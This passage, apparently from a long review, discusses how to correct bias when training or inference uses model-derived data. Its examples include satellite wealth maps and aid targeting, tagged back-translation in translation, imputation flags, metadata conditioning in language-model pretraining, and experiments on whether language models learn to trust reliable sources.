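Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud averaged the held-back clusters by district and compared predicted with measured wealth. Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and lowered the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In districts with at least 100 clusters, the corrected slope was 0.99, so almost no shrinkage remained.

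They also retrained the network with a penalty for bias in any fifth of the wealth range. This raised the slope for individual clusters to 0.99 without a later correction, but the share of variance explained fell to 67–70 per cent.

Two further tests concerned treatment effects. One used simulated data with known effects, and the other used World Bank and Chinese aid projects, grouped by funder and sector. For each group, the aid test compared villages surveyed three to eight years after their district had a project with villages in other districts. The table shows how much the estimate from predictions rose with each one-point increase in the true effect (simulation) or in the measured wealth difference (aid test).

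| Method | Slope, simulation | Slope, aid projects | Average error, aid projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear calibration | 1.01 | 1.22 | about 3.0 |
| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Fresh measurements for 10% of cases | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Linear calibration worked in the simulation but made the aid estimates much worse, probably because the uncorrected aid estimates had hardly shrunk. Their slope was 0.96, compared with 0.79 for individual clusters, and 0.96/0.79 is 1.22, which matches the overshoot in the table. Districts with and without projects probably differ in ways that are easy to see from above, such as how built-up they are, so the predictions preserve most of the gap between them.

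The aid test is also weak evidence about the effects of aid. Villages in districts with Chinese health projects were 19.7 points wealthier than the comparison villages, a gap larger than the standard deviation of wealth across the whole dataset. Health projects cannot plausibly have caused the whole gap. The funders probably chose richer districts, so the test mainly shows that the corrected map reproduces existing differences between places.

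### When the correction works without new measurements

Tweedie's correction still needs ground truth from the original surveys to estimate the error variance, σ². A user can do without new measurements only if images and wealth have the same relationship in the new setting. If tin roofs have become common among poor households since the surveys, for example, the old σ² no longer describes the map's errors.

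The errors must also be normally distributed, equally variable everywhere and unrelated to the predictions. The published figures suggest that the last condition nearly holds. The theory requires the slope of truth on prediction to be 1. That slope equals the squared correlation (0.75) divided by the slope of prediction on truth (0.79), which is about 0.95.

When comparing groups, predicted wealth must differ between them only because true wealth differs. If a project builds a road that makes a village look richer than it is, the correction will count the visible change as a change in wealth.

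In the derivation, σ² is the error at places the network has not seen, but Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud found that this estimate over-corrected as the network began to overfit. They recommend using the error on the training clusters instead, which is smaller in an overfitted network and so weakens the correction. This worked in their aid test, which needed a stretch of only about 4 per cent, but there is no theoretical reason to expect the training error to be the right size elsewhere.

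*Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich 2026) raises the more basic objection that a model can predict differences between places very well and still miss changes within them. Suppose households' consumption differs permanently with a standard deviation of 1,400, fluctuates over time with a standard deviation of 600, and rises by 200 after a cash transfer. A model that predicts only the permanent part, for example from the neighbourhood, explains 84 per cent of the variance among untreated households. The transfer does not move anyone to another neighbourhood, so the estimated effect is zero, even after the predictions are stretched.

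Reich cites a randomised trial of cash transfers in Togo in which measured outcomes showed an effect but machine-learning predictions of those outcomes did not. The proposed check requires measurements of the same untreated households or places in two periods, so that a researcher can regress the change in the predictions on the change in the measurements. If the slope is near zero, the model will probably miss a treatment effect too. A slope near one is encouraging, but Reich's evidence for the method comes from simulations. Predictions may also track ordinary fluctuations better or worse than they track the effects of a programme.

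### Prediction-powered inference

A small set of new measurements avoids most of these assumptions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). A researcher makes predictions for many places, measures the truth at a few of them, and subtracts the average prediction error found there. For a mean, with N predicted places and n other places that also have a measurement, the estimate is

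θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ]

where f(X) is the prediction from image X. The first sum runs over the N places and the second over the n measured ones.

Suppose a map predicts an average score of 30 across 2,000 villages. Interviewers visit another 100 villages, chosen at random from the same region. The map's average for these villages is 31, but the interviewers measure an average of 27. The map is therefore about 4 points too high, and the corrected average is 30 − 4, or 26.

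The combined estimate is also more precise than the survey alone. If true scores have a standard deviation of 16, the 100 interviews alone give a standard error of 16/√100, or 1.6 points. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 14 and their errors one of 8, the corrected estimate has a standard error of

√(14²/2,000 + 8²/100) = 0.86.

The corrected estimate has a 95 per cent interval of 26 ± 1.7, compared with 27 ± 3.1 for the survey alone. Interviews alone would need to cover about 350 villages to reach the same precision. But if the prediction errors varied more than wealth itself, the correction would make the estimate less precise than the survey.

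The same calculation works for an aid programme if the researcher measures both treated and untreated villages. If the programme adds 5 points and the map shows none of it, the map's average error will differ by 5 points between the two groups. Subtracting each group's average error from its map estimate recovers the effect, so the method also answers Reich's objection.

The measured places must be representative of the others. *PPI++* (2023), which adapts the method to problems with many unknown quantities, assumes that the measured and unmeasured cases come from the same distribution. The model also must not have been trained on the new measurements, or its errors at those places will look too small.

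In the aid test, taking new measurements for 10 per cent of the cases gave a slope of 0.98, but the small sample added noise, so the average error of 0.73 was slightly higher than with no correction. With more measurements, the method did better than Tweedie's correction. But Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud note that surveys of this quality cost millions of dollars, and that cuts at USAID make new DHS data unlikely.

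### City, countryside and who receives aid

An agency that gives aid to the poorest fifth of areas needs only to know how all the areas rank by poverty. Linear calibration does not change the ranking, so it cannot correct mistakes in which areas are selected.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock studied such mistakes in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Peru and the United States. They trained a separate model for each country on three-quarters of its regions and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and true wealth rankings ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 when calculated across whole countries, but from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. Much of the maps' apparent accuracy came from distinguishing cities from countryside.

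In simulated programmes for the poorest fifth of regions, using the maps to allocate aid gave rural areas too little in eight countries, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Shrinkage towards the mean had made poor rural areas look too rich. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth is less closely tied to urbanisation there, and the models apparently overestimated wealth in poor urban areas because those areas were built up.

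Aiken and colleagues then adjusted the average predictions separately for urban and rural areas. This often brought the allocation closer to the correct one, but it could make the allocation worse where the main problem was missing the urban poor. The adjustment also required reliable urban and rural labels everywhere. When the researchers used labels predicted from the satellite images, the allocation did not significantly improve in most countries.

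Errors for single neighbourhoods are large even without a systematic difference between city and countryside. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model that explained 75 per cent of the variance, even in test areas kept geographically apart from the training areas. They calculated a range for each neighbourhood, widening the ranges until 90 per cent of them covered the measured value. The median range was 28.7 points wide. A range that wide, centred on the average, runs from households with basic floors and few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

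With a poverty line of 20, the point predictions placed 20 per cent of the poor neighbourhoods above the line. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues therefore allowed the method to leave neighbourhoods unclassified. It classified 69 per cent of them, keeping the error rate at 5 per cent on each side of the line, and left the rest for a survey. In simulations for 17 countries, a related procedure delivered more aid per eligible recipient than surveying everyone or dividing the money equally. Its error limits hold on average but not for every subgroup, and they require calibration data that resemble the place of use.

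### A fixed budget in Sri Lanka

Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, tested how well a map identifies the poorest quarter of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions. Their models used mobile-phone records and satellite data from 2013, and they compared the results with an index of household assets from the 2012 census. They repeatedly held whole districts out of training, so that a model was never tested on a district it had learned from.

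The best models found 83 per cent of the poorest quarter of divisions. Choosing the divisions that were darkest at night found 45 per cent, and a random choice would find 25 per cent. If a budget covered about 3,500 divisions, using the best models to choose them would still miss roughly 600 of the poorest and include as many less poor ones instead.

The model's accuracy fell sharply in some regions left out of its training data. When the researchers withheld one province at a time, the model identified 94 per cent of the poorest quarter in the Western Province but only 46 per cent in the Northern Province. Splitting the divisions at random instead raised the national result from 83 to 87 per cent. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud also used a random split to hold back African clusters, so their results may be similarly optimistic for regions without any survey.

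The asset index was itself an imperfect reference. Algama and colleagues compared it with estimates of consumption poverty for 331 larger districts. The 25 poorest districts by assets included only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption, so a model that reproduced the asset index perfectly would miss the other eight. The consumption figures are also model-derived. The statistical office and the World Bank estimated them by combining a household survey with the census. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in those estimates, and some from the difference between owning few assets and consuming little.

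### What a label would need to include

The label "predicted from satellite images" would be reason enough not to treat a wealth map as a survey, but correcting the map requires information about its errors. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud release their map of Africa with the quantities needed for Tweedie's correction, and Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues publish a range for every square of their map.

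Even an accurate figure for the error can mislead if it is applied to a different question. The slope of 0.79 was right for individual clusters, but dividing the aid estimates by it turned an understatement of 4 per cent into an overstatement of 22 per cent. Neither figure shows how the map's estimates would change if a programme made the same villages richer.

A learning algorithm has the same problem even when the predicted values are labeled, because it can learn to correct them only if some places also have measurements.

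## Training experiments that mark where data came from

A developer who knows which training cases came from a model can mark them for the learner. Researchers test whether this helps by training on the same data with and without the marks. Most of these experiments use text, and the oldest come from machine translation, where developers had mixed human and machine translations for years before large language models became common.

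### Back-translation and the tag

A neural translation system learns from pairs of sentences that people have translated. Such pairs are scarce, while text in a single language is plentiful. Back-translation turns that text into extra training pairs. To build an English–German system, a developer

1. trains a German–English model on the human translations,
2. uses it to translate millions of German news sentences into English, and
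3. trains the English–German system on the human pairs together with the new ones, which have machine-made English as input and original German as the target.

In back-translation, a person wrote the German target, so the system can learn good German from it even if the English source is clumsy. Training a weather model on ERA5 differs because the target itself is model-derived.

In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) put a reserved word in front of every machine-made input sentence and left the human translations unmarked. The table gives their results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human reference. The German and French columns show averages over several years of test sets.

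| Training data | English–German | English–Romanian | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| With unmarked back-translations | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With noise added to the back-translations | 34.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

For French, the same synthetic sentences lowered the score by 3.6 points without the tag and raised it by 1.3 points with it. This is the least certain of the three comparisons, because Caswell and colleagues ran each French set-up only once. Their scores were also lower than those in earlier work, and they suspect poor tuning was the cause.

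The third row of the table comes from an earlier finding that back-translation worked better when researchers dropped and shuffled words in the machine-made sentences. Those researchers attributed the improvement to more varied input. Caswell and colleagues argued that the noise helped mainly by accidentally marking which sentences were machine-made. To test this, they added the same noise to the human-translated sentences, so that it no longer distinguished the two sources. The English–German score fell to 32.1, and tagging the back-translations raised it again to 33.5. When only the back-translations were noisy, adding a tag did not improve the score further.

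They also put the tag in front of ordinary test sentences, so that the system translated them as if they were machine-made. The English–German score fell from 33.2 to 30.3. The share of words copied unchanged from the English rose from 8.9 to 10.7 per cent, close to the 11.4 per cent in the back-translated data. The system had learned the patterns of the synthetic data but used them mostly when the tag was present, as expected if it had learned to translate differently for each origin.

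Caswell and colleagues also repeated the process, using their improved English–Romanian system to build a better Romanian–English one, making new back-translations with it and training again. The tagged system gained an average of 0.7 points across the development and test sets, while the untagged one did not improve. The same experiment with German produced no gains or losses, and Caswell and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such small effects.

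### Original and translated test sentences

Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, explained much of the tag's effect by separating test sentences that were original writing from those that were human translations. Many sentences in the standard news tests are translations. Like machine output, translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing. The table shows how back-translation changed BLEU compared with training on human translations alone.

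| Test set | Input sentences | Unmarked back-translations | Tagged back-translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, 2014 | Originally English | −12.1 | +1.5 |
| English–French, 2014 | Translated into English | +6.1 | +3.0 |
| German–English, 2018 | Originally German | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| German–English, 2018 | Translated into German | +10.4 | +7.0 |

Without a tag, the systems became better at translating text that had itself been translated and worse at translating original text. Adding the tag removed most of the loss and kept much of the gain, which is a good tradeoff because people usually want to translate original text.

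When Marie and colleagues added a million back-translations to only 200,000 human-translated pairs, translations of both kinds of input improved with or without the tag. They call the tag's effect in this setting negligible, but it added about one point on average for original text in the two German–English directions.

BLEU probably exaggerates the damage from unmarked back-translations. When the source sentence is original text, the reference is a translation, so BLEU rewards wording typical of translators. In *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back Translation*, professional translators judged that back-translation improved translations of both original and translated text. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, asked four English speakers to rate French–English translations on a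 five-point scale. For sentences originally in French, accuracy ratings were almost the same with back-translation (4.15) as without it (4.18), and fluency ratings were higher (4.05 against 3.87). If BLEU does exaggerate the damage, tagging back-translations also prevents less harm than BLEU suggests.

### Machine-made targets

In forward translation, the developer machine-translates original English sentences into German and trains on the result, so the target text is machine-made. Caswell and colleagues also tagged this kind of data, but the tag made no substantial difference and often lowered the score by about 0.2 points. In the German experiment, forward translation with or without a tag did worse than human translations alone.

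They report only briefly that tagging forward translations did not help, but forward translation is the closest of these arrangements to training a weather model on ERA5. In theory, the tag should help because it lets the system learn one kind of output for machine-made pairs and another for human ones. One possible reason it did not is that the forward translations came from a model trained on the same human pairs, so the new system might have made many of the same errors anyway.

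Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, had more success with labels for the target. They wanted French output that read like original French. Most collections of translated sentences do not record which side is the original, so they trained a classifier to guess. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. They then marked every training pair whose French side was classified as original.

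At test time, the researchers gave the system original English sentences and requested original-style French. The training data contained no such pairs, because at least one side of every pair was a translation. The system's BLEU score was 41.5, compared with 43.9 for a system trained without marks. But French speakers found its output more fluent in 32 per cent of comparisons and less fluent in 27 per cent, and rated the rest as equal. Its average score for conveying the meaning was also higher, at 4.72 on a six-point scale compared with 4.51.

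The fluency result is weak because the raters often disagreed and the researchers did not repeat the human evaluation for German. Still, the system combined two kinds of text that it had never seen together in training, and the output was apparently better. A label can therefore be useful even when a developer has no observed examples of exactly the right kind, although the extrapolation may not work.

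Riley and colleagues also tried labels based on simple rules, such as using the relative length of the two sentences to identify the original. On sentences originally written in French, the setting that should have suited them scored 36.2, compared with 44.5 for the system without labels, so a provenance label that follows the wrong feature can be much worse than none.

### One tag for each source

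*No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes a translation model for about 200 languages, trained on human translations and three other sources: sentence pairs that a program had found on the web, back-translations from a neural model, and back-translations from an older statistical method. On a smaller version of this data, the developers compared training without tags, with one tag for all three other sources, and with a separate tag for each. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

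| Tags | From English | Into English | Between other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 54.8 | 40.8 |
| One shared tag | 44.0 | 55.5 | 40.7 |
| One tag per source | 44.2 | 55.9 | 41.1 |

In translation to and from English, most of the improvement came from having any tag, and separate tags added another 0.2 to 0.4 chrF++ points. *No Language Left Behind* also compares chrF++ with human ratings and reports that people could often detect a difference of 0.5 points, so users might not notice the extra gain from separate tags.

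The benefit was large for languages with very little training data. A single tag improved translation from English into these languages from 31.9 to 34.2. Marie and colleagues' small-data result, which seems to conflict with this one, came from systems each trained on a single language pair, while the multilingual model also learned from other pairs with much more data.

More tags do not always help. Caswell and colleagues gave each back-translation one of ten tags for the year its original news article appeared. The system did no better than with one tag for all of them, probably because the year had little to do with the errors in the translations. The sources in *No Language Left Behind* came from different methods, which are more likely to produce different errors.

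### Sorting the data instead of tagging it

Developers can also use the origin of data to decide the order of training. In *Tag-less Back-Translation*, Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Garba (2019) trained a system first on back-translations alone and then on human translations. They compared this method with tagging, using two small collections of about 130,000 and 150,000 human-translated pairs, with three back-translations for each human pair.

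| Training method | Vietnamese–English BLEU | German–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 22.2 | 21.0 |
| Unmarked mixture | 25.3 | 25.9 |
| Tagged mixture | 25.1 | 27.8 |
| Back-translations first, human translations last | 26.8 | 28.8 |

The order of the training data mattered. A Vietnamese–English system that trained on human translations first and back-translations last scored 18.9, lower than a system that never used back-translations. The back-translations apparently overwrote part of what the system had learned from the human translations.

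Abdulmumin and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid tags, but it still requires the developer to know the origin of every sentence. Their result supports a different use of that knowledge and does not count against its value. The result also depended on how they built the vocabulary of word pieces. For the best version, they built it from both sources at the start. When they built it from the back-translations alone and changed it later, the German–English score was 26.0, lower than with tags. They used small recurrent networks, an older design than the one in the other translation experiments, so the ranking may not hold for larger systems.

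Weather modellers use the same order, pretraining on ERA5 and then fine-tuning on operational analyses or observations. In the translation experiments, the human data used last covered the same kind of task as the synthetic data, but weather stations cover only part of the world. Fine-tuning on their readings may therefore correct a bias inherited from ERA5 near the stations and leave it in place elsewhere.

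### Recognising the origin without a tag

A system trained without tags may still be able to distinguish some sources, because machine-made text has recognisable features. Bogoychev and Sennrich measured how well a French–English system could do this. They trained it entirely on synthetic pairs, mixing forward translations, where the French input was original, with back-translations, where it was machine-made. The system had to begin each output with a word indicating whether the pair was originally in French or English, using only the French sentence.

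The classifier correctly labelled 83 per cent of the training sentences. On test sentences translated by people, where there was no machine output to recognise, it was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. It leaned heavily towards labelling sentences as original, recognising 89 per cent of original French sentences but only 49 per cent of those translated from English. Its clues in the test sentences may have included subject matter, since French newspapers write more about Quebec elections and English ones more about American politics.

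The system learned to identify the origin of text because its training rewarded correct answers about it. Ordinary translation training does not reward this, so a system might ignore the same clues. Still, the result shows that text often contains information about its origin. This may explain why tags sometimes add little, and it suggests that they are most useful when model-derived data look like observations, as when an hourly temperature from ERA5 is the same number as one from a station.

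### A column for imputed values

The simplest mark in a table is a missing-value indicator, an extra column that contains 1 for each filled-in entry and 0 for each original one. How much it helps depends on why the values are missing and how the learner can use the column.

Suppose a bank predicts monthly savings from hourly wages, and people save 10 euros more per month for each additional euro of hourly wage. Seven in ten customers state their wage, which averages 20 euros. The rest earn 26 euros on average, but the bank enters 20 for them. A linear regression finds the correct slope, but its predictions are on average 18 euros too high for customers who stated their wage and 42 euros too low for those who did not. If the bank adds an indicator that marks imputed wages, the regression adds 60 euros to the predictions for those customers, and the predictions are right on average for both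 groups.

This correction depends on the reason for the missing answers. If the bank introduces a new form and average earners start skipping the question by accident, adding 60 euros will make the predictions for them worse.

If wages are missing purely by chance, the correct addition in this example is zero, so the regression estimates an extra number for no benefit. One extra column does little harm, but a table with 100 incomplete inputs needs 100 indicators. If the noise variance is 1, the σ²d/n formula for linear regression shows that doubling the inputs from 100 to 200 raises the squared error due to chance from 0.1 to 0.2 with 1,000 cases, but only from 0.001 to 0.002 with 100,000.

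An indicator can help even when values are missing by chance, if the relationship is curved. Suppose the outcome is the square of the wage, and the missing wages are equally likely to be 15 or 25 euros. The bank enters 20, whose square is 400, but the average outcome is (225 + 625)/2, or 425. A learner with an indicator can add 25 to its predictions where the wage was filled in.

A flexible learner can also use the indicator column to change how much weight it gives to other inputs. For example, education may add little to a prediction of savings when the wage is known but help more when the wage is a guess. An ordinary linear regression has a single coefficient for education, so it cannot make this adjustment unless the analyst adds an interaction term between education and the indicator.

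The same limitation can make a flag useless when the imputed values are the target. In the earlier example of match bias, imputing three in ten wages shrank the measured union gap from 4 dollars to 2.80. Adding an imputation flag to the regression leaves the gap at 2.80, because the flag can only shift all imputed wages by the same amount, and the gap is 4 dollars among reported wages but zero among imputed ones. To recover the 4 dollars, an analyst has to let the union gap differ between reported and imputed wages, or drop the imputed ones.

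As in translation, a learner can sometimes distinguish model-derived values without a flag. If a bank enters a wage of exactly 20.00 euros for three in ten customers, a decision tree can isolate that value and treat it separately. This would be much harder if the bank had imputed each wage from a regression with random noise, because the entries would look like real answers.

### Web addresses in language-model training

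Metadata conditioning tags the web pages used to train a language model by putting information about each page, such as its address, before the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested their method, MeCo, on models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document, and trained the model to predict only the document. The last 10 per cent used plain documents, to prepare the model for questions without an address.

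In the main experiment, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens, or word pieces. It averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data. A model that skipped the final phase and trained with addresses to the end scored only 50.3 when tested without them.

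Gao and colleagues then replaced every website name with a random string, always using the same string for the same site. The average score was again 56.7. The benefit therefore came from marking which documents belonged together, rather than from the meaning of a name like "Wikipedia". For labels of origin, an arbitrary code for each source should work as well as a description.

A label that names the source website does not show whether the data were observed or model-derived. A statistical office may publish survey results and imputed figures on the same site, and both would get the same label. Two news reports on one site would also share a label even if one described a measured temperature and the other a simulated one.

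Adding a web address to a question changed the MeCo model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, with no solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7 per cent without an address, 60.9 with a trivia website's address, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. The model had evidently associated different kinds of text with different sites. These scores do not show whether it had discounted false statements from particular sites, because Gao and colleagues did not include claims that were true on one site and false on another. The trivia address may simply have made the model write in the style of a quiz.

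### Replications with other labels

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared three kinds of label: the full web address, a quality score from a classifier, and a label for topic and format. They tested these on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They mixed in 10 per cent unlabelled documents throughout training instead of saving them for the end.

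A model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training. The gain from addresses appeared only when each test question followed five solved examples.

| Label during training | Average score, no examples | Average score, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
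| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| MeCo method | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain in their own setting (last row), where leaving the plain documents until the end was no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, the model and the test software may be responsible. The gains are also small in absolute terms. Scores rise so slowly late in training that an improvement of about one percentage point corresponds to 40 billion tokens, and modest chance differences in scores could therefore change the estimated saving considerably.

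Combining labels did not help either. With both the address and the quality score, the five-example average fell to 46.1, below ordinary training.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality scores had failed because they were too coarse. The dataset had already excluded poor documents, so rounding the remaining scores to whole numbers left only three levels. With one decimal place, the score worked about as well as the address and matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens. More specific topic labels, written freely by a language model, matched it after 80 billion.

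They also tried placing labels after the document and training the model to predict them. Addresses now gave almost no improvement, while the coarse quality score, which had not helped in front of the document, matched the ordinary result after 80 billion tokens. The detailed topic labels did so in either position. Predicting a label after the document trains the model to recognise quality or subject matter, much as Bogoychev and Sennrich's system had to recognise the original language. The label cannot help the model interpret the document, because the model reads the label last.

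Part of the benefit may come from the extra tokens themselves rather than the content of the labels. *Beyond URLs* also reports an experiment with five new tokens that were the same for every document and so carried no information about it. The average score with these tokens was 47.1, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training, 47.3 for the detailed quality score and 47.7 for the address. The paper found that the model's attention to the tokens reflected document quality, so the model may have used them to store its own estimate of quality. Experiments on provenance labels therefore need a comparison with empty labels. Without one, researchers may attribute an effect of the extra tokens to the information about origin.

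Fine detail matters, but a simple division into observed and model-derived data may still be useful. In translation, a single tag was enough for most of the gain. The tag identified exactly the synthetic sentences, which shared systematic features that affected the output. A broad topic label, by contrast, mostly repeats what the first few lines of a document already show. How well a label matches a difference in errors probably matters more than how many categories it has.

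### Questions without a label

Training with labels can also make a model worse when users leave the labels out of their prompts. Fan and colleagues describe experiments by Higuchi and colleagues, who trained language models on artificial text generated by sets of grammatical rules, with labels identifying the rules behind each text. Training with labels helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to work out which rules applied, but with short prompts it could produce worse results than training without them.

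A likely explanation is that a model trained with source labels gets less practice at inferring the source from the text. A long prompt makes up for this because it contains many clues. The five solved examples in Fan and colleagues' tests may have had the same effect. Both the help and the harm from labels may be smaller in practice, because real web pages are less orderly than artificial grammars, and an address describes a page much less completely than a set of rules describes a generated sentence.

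Which documents are left unmarked also affects how a model answers unlabelled questions. Suppose nine documents in ten give the correct date of an event and the tenth, from an unreliable source, gives a wrong one. With labels, a model can learn which date goes with which source. But MeCo's plain documents come from all sources, so the best prediction for an unlabelled question still gives the wrong date a probability of 10 per cent. Tagged back-translation avoids this by tagging only the synthetic sentences, so unmarked sentences are always human data. A language-model developer could do the same by labelling only the unreliable source throughout training. The best prediction for an unlabelled question would then be the correct date.

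## Whether language models learn which sources to rely on

A developer who labels only the unreliable source has to know which source that is. A language model might learn this from its training data, because a source that is often wrong will contradict other documents. The model could then absorb more from sources that have proved accurate during training, and give more weight to the better of two sources in a prompt when it answers a question. It may have one of these abilities without the other, because a prompt shows both statements and their sources side by side, while conflicting documents in the training data may be millions of pages apart.

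### Two invented news sources

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran an early test of the first ability on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot's task differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source, each matching one of the two accounts. If TechNews had a reliability of 75 per cent, three-quarters of these descriptions agreed with it and the rest with BusinessNews. The researchers then asked the trained model what the other 20 chatbots do.

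| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 had identified the more reliable source, but these scores do not show whether it had learned how much more reliable that source was. TechNews is right 75 per cent of the time, so its account is the best guess for every chatbot, and a model that always gives its most probable answer should match TechNews every time. To weigh the evidence, the model would also have to assign that account a probability of about 75 per cent.

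A simpler explanation is also possible: GPT-3 may have learned only that unattributed text agrees with TechNews. The test questions named no source, and unattributed training text usually repeated TechNews. A translation system trained with tagged back-translations similarly learns that untagged sentences are human. This could still help developers, since a small set of checked cases with no named source might be enough to steer a model towards the better source.

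The model only had to recall a description in that experiment. In a separate experiment with a single source, Berglund and colleagues tested whether models could act on what they had read. For example, a model trained on the statement that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German should answer in German itself. GPT-3 did this in 17 per cent of cases when the training data contained 300 paraphrases of each description. When the data repeated one sentence 300 times, it did no better than before training. Early attempts to combine this task with sources of different reliability were inconclusive.

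### Aliases for famous people

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a source's past reliability changes what a model later learns from it. The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open research model, and a dataset in which random aliases replaced the names of 4,000 famous people.

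In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did for a living (queen). It also trained on definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name, such as a tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra". The two tags were random six-character strings with no prior meaning. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link an alias to Socrates when the answers placed the alias's owner in the United Kingdom.

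The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for other people. All were true, but about 320 had the reliable tag and 320 the unreliable one. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases without showing any tags. The model answered more accurately when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, each with new tags and aliases.

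A gap after the first stage would have been unsurprising, because the model had been trained on consistent information about one group of aliases and contradictory information about the other. In the second stage, both groups had the same number of definitions, all true, and the model predicted the text of both equally well. No training question rewarded it for using one group more than the other. The groups differed only in their tags, whose meaning the model had learned in the first stage from statements about other people. The first stage had therefore changed how much the model learned from a new sentence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn although the training objective doesn't require it. They say a model internalises a statement if it answers later questions as if the statement were true.

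### Reliability, model size and word order

The researchers also varied how reliably the tags indicated true and false definitions in the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect. As the tags became more reliable, the gap between how strongly the model internalised definitions with each tag widened. At 95 per cent reliability, the model internalised false definitions with the usually reliable tag more than true ones with the usually unreliable tag, even though five training questions about each alias indicated whether its definition was true. A model that treated data labels this way could adopt an occasional faulty reading from a good instrument even when other data contradicted it.

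Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may partly reflect general knowledge, since a model needs facts such as where Socrates lived to detect that a definition is false. But the effect does not require pretraining on large amounts of text, since it also appeared in an image network and, weakly, in a small language model trained from scratch on number puzzles.

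When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, the tags had an effect only if the name came last in the definition. If the name came before the alias, the model could hardly answer. This fits a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B". The benefit of a provenance label may therefore depend on how a sentence presents the fact as well as on the label.

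### Why the tags might change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two mechanisms. The first involves gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model's parameters. Training in small random batches tends to lead to parameters for which the gradients of different examples point the same way. In the first stage, learning a reliable definition helps the model answer questions about the same alias, so the gradients of the definition and the questions can become aligned. Training on a later definition with the same tag would then also improve the model's answers about that definition's alias. For aliases the model had not yet seen, the researchers found that these gradients were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. Larger batches weakened the effect, as expected under this mechanism, but they also made the model worse overall, so the evidence is not conclusive.

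The model might instead store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The classifier failed with the standard word order, so the model probably does not look up the tag each time it answers. It might still retrieve only from where it stores reliable definitions.

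Neither mechanism explains one result from the second stage, which also included true definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they combined both stages into one, the model did best on definitions with the reliable tag. The ranking of the two familiar tags therefore does not show that the model had learned to rely on the good source more than on an unknown one. A developer who adds a dataset under a new label could not assume the model would treat it with caution.

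### Reputation and repetition in training documents

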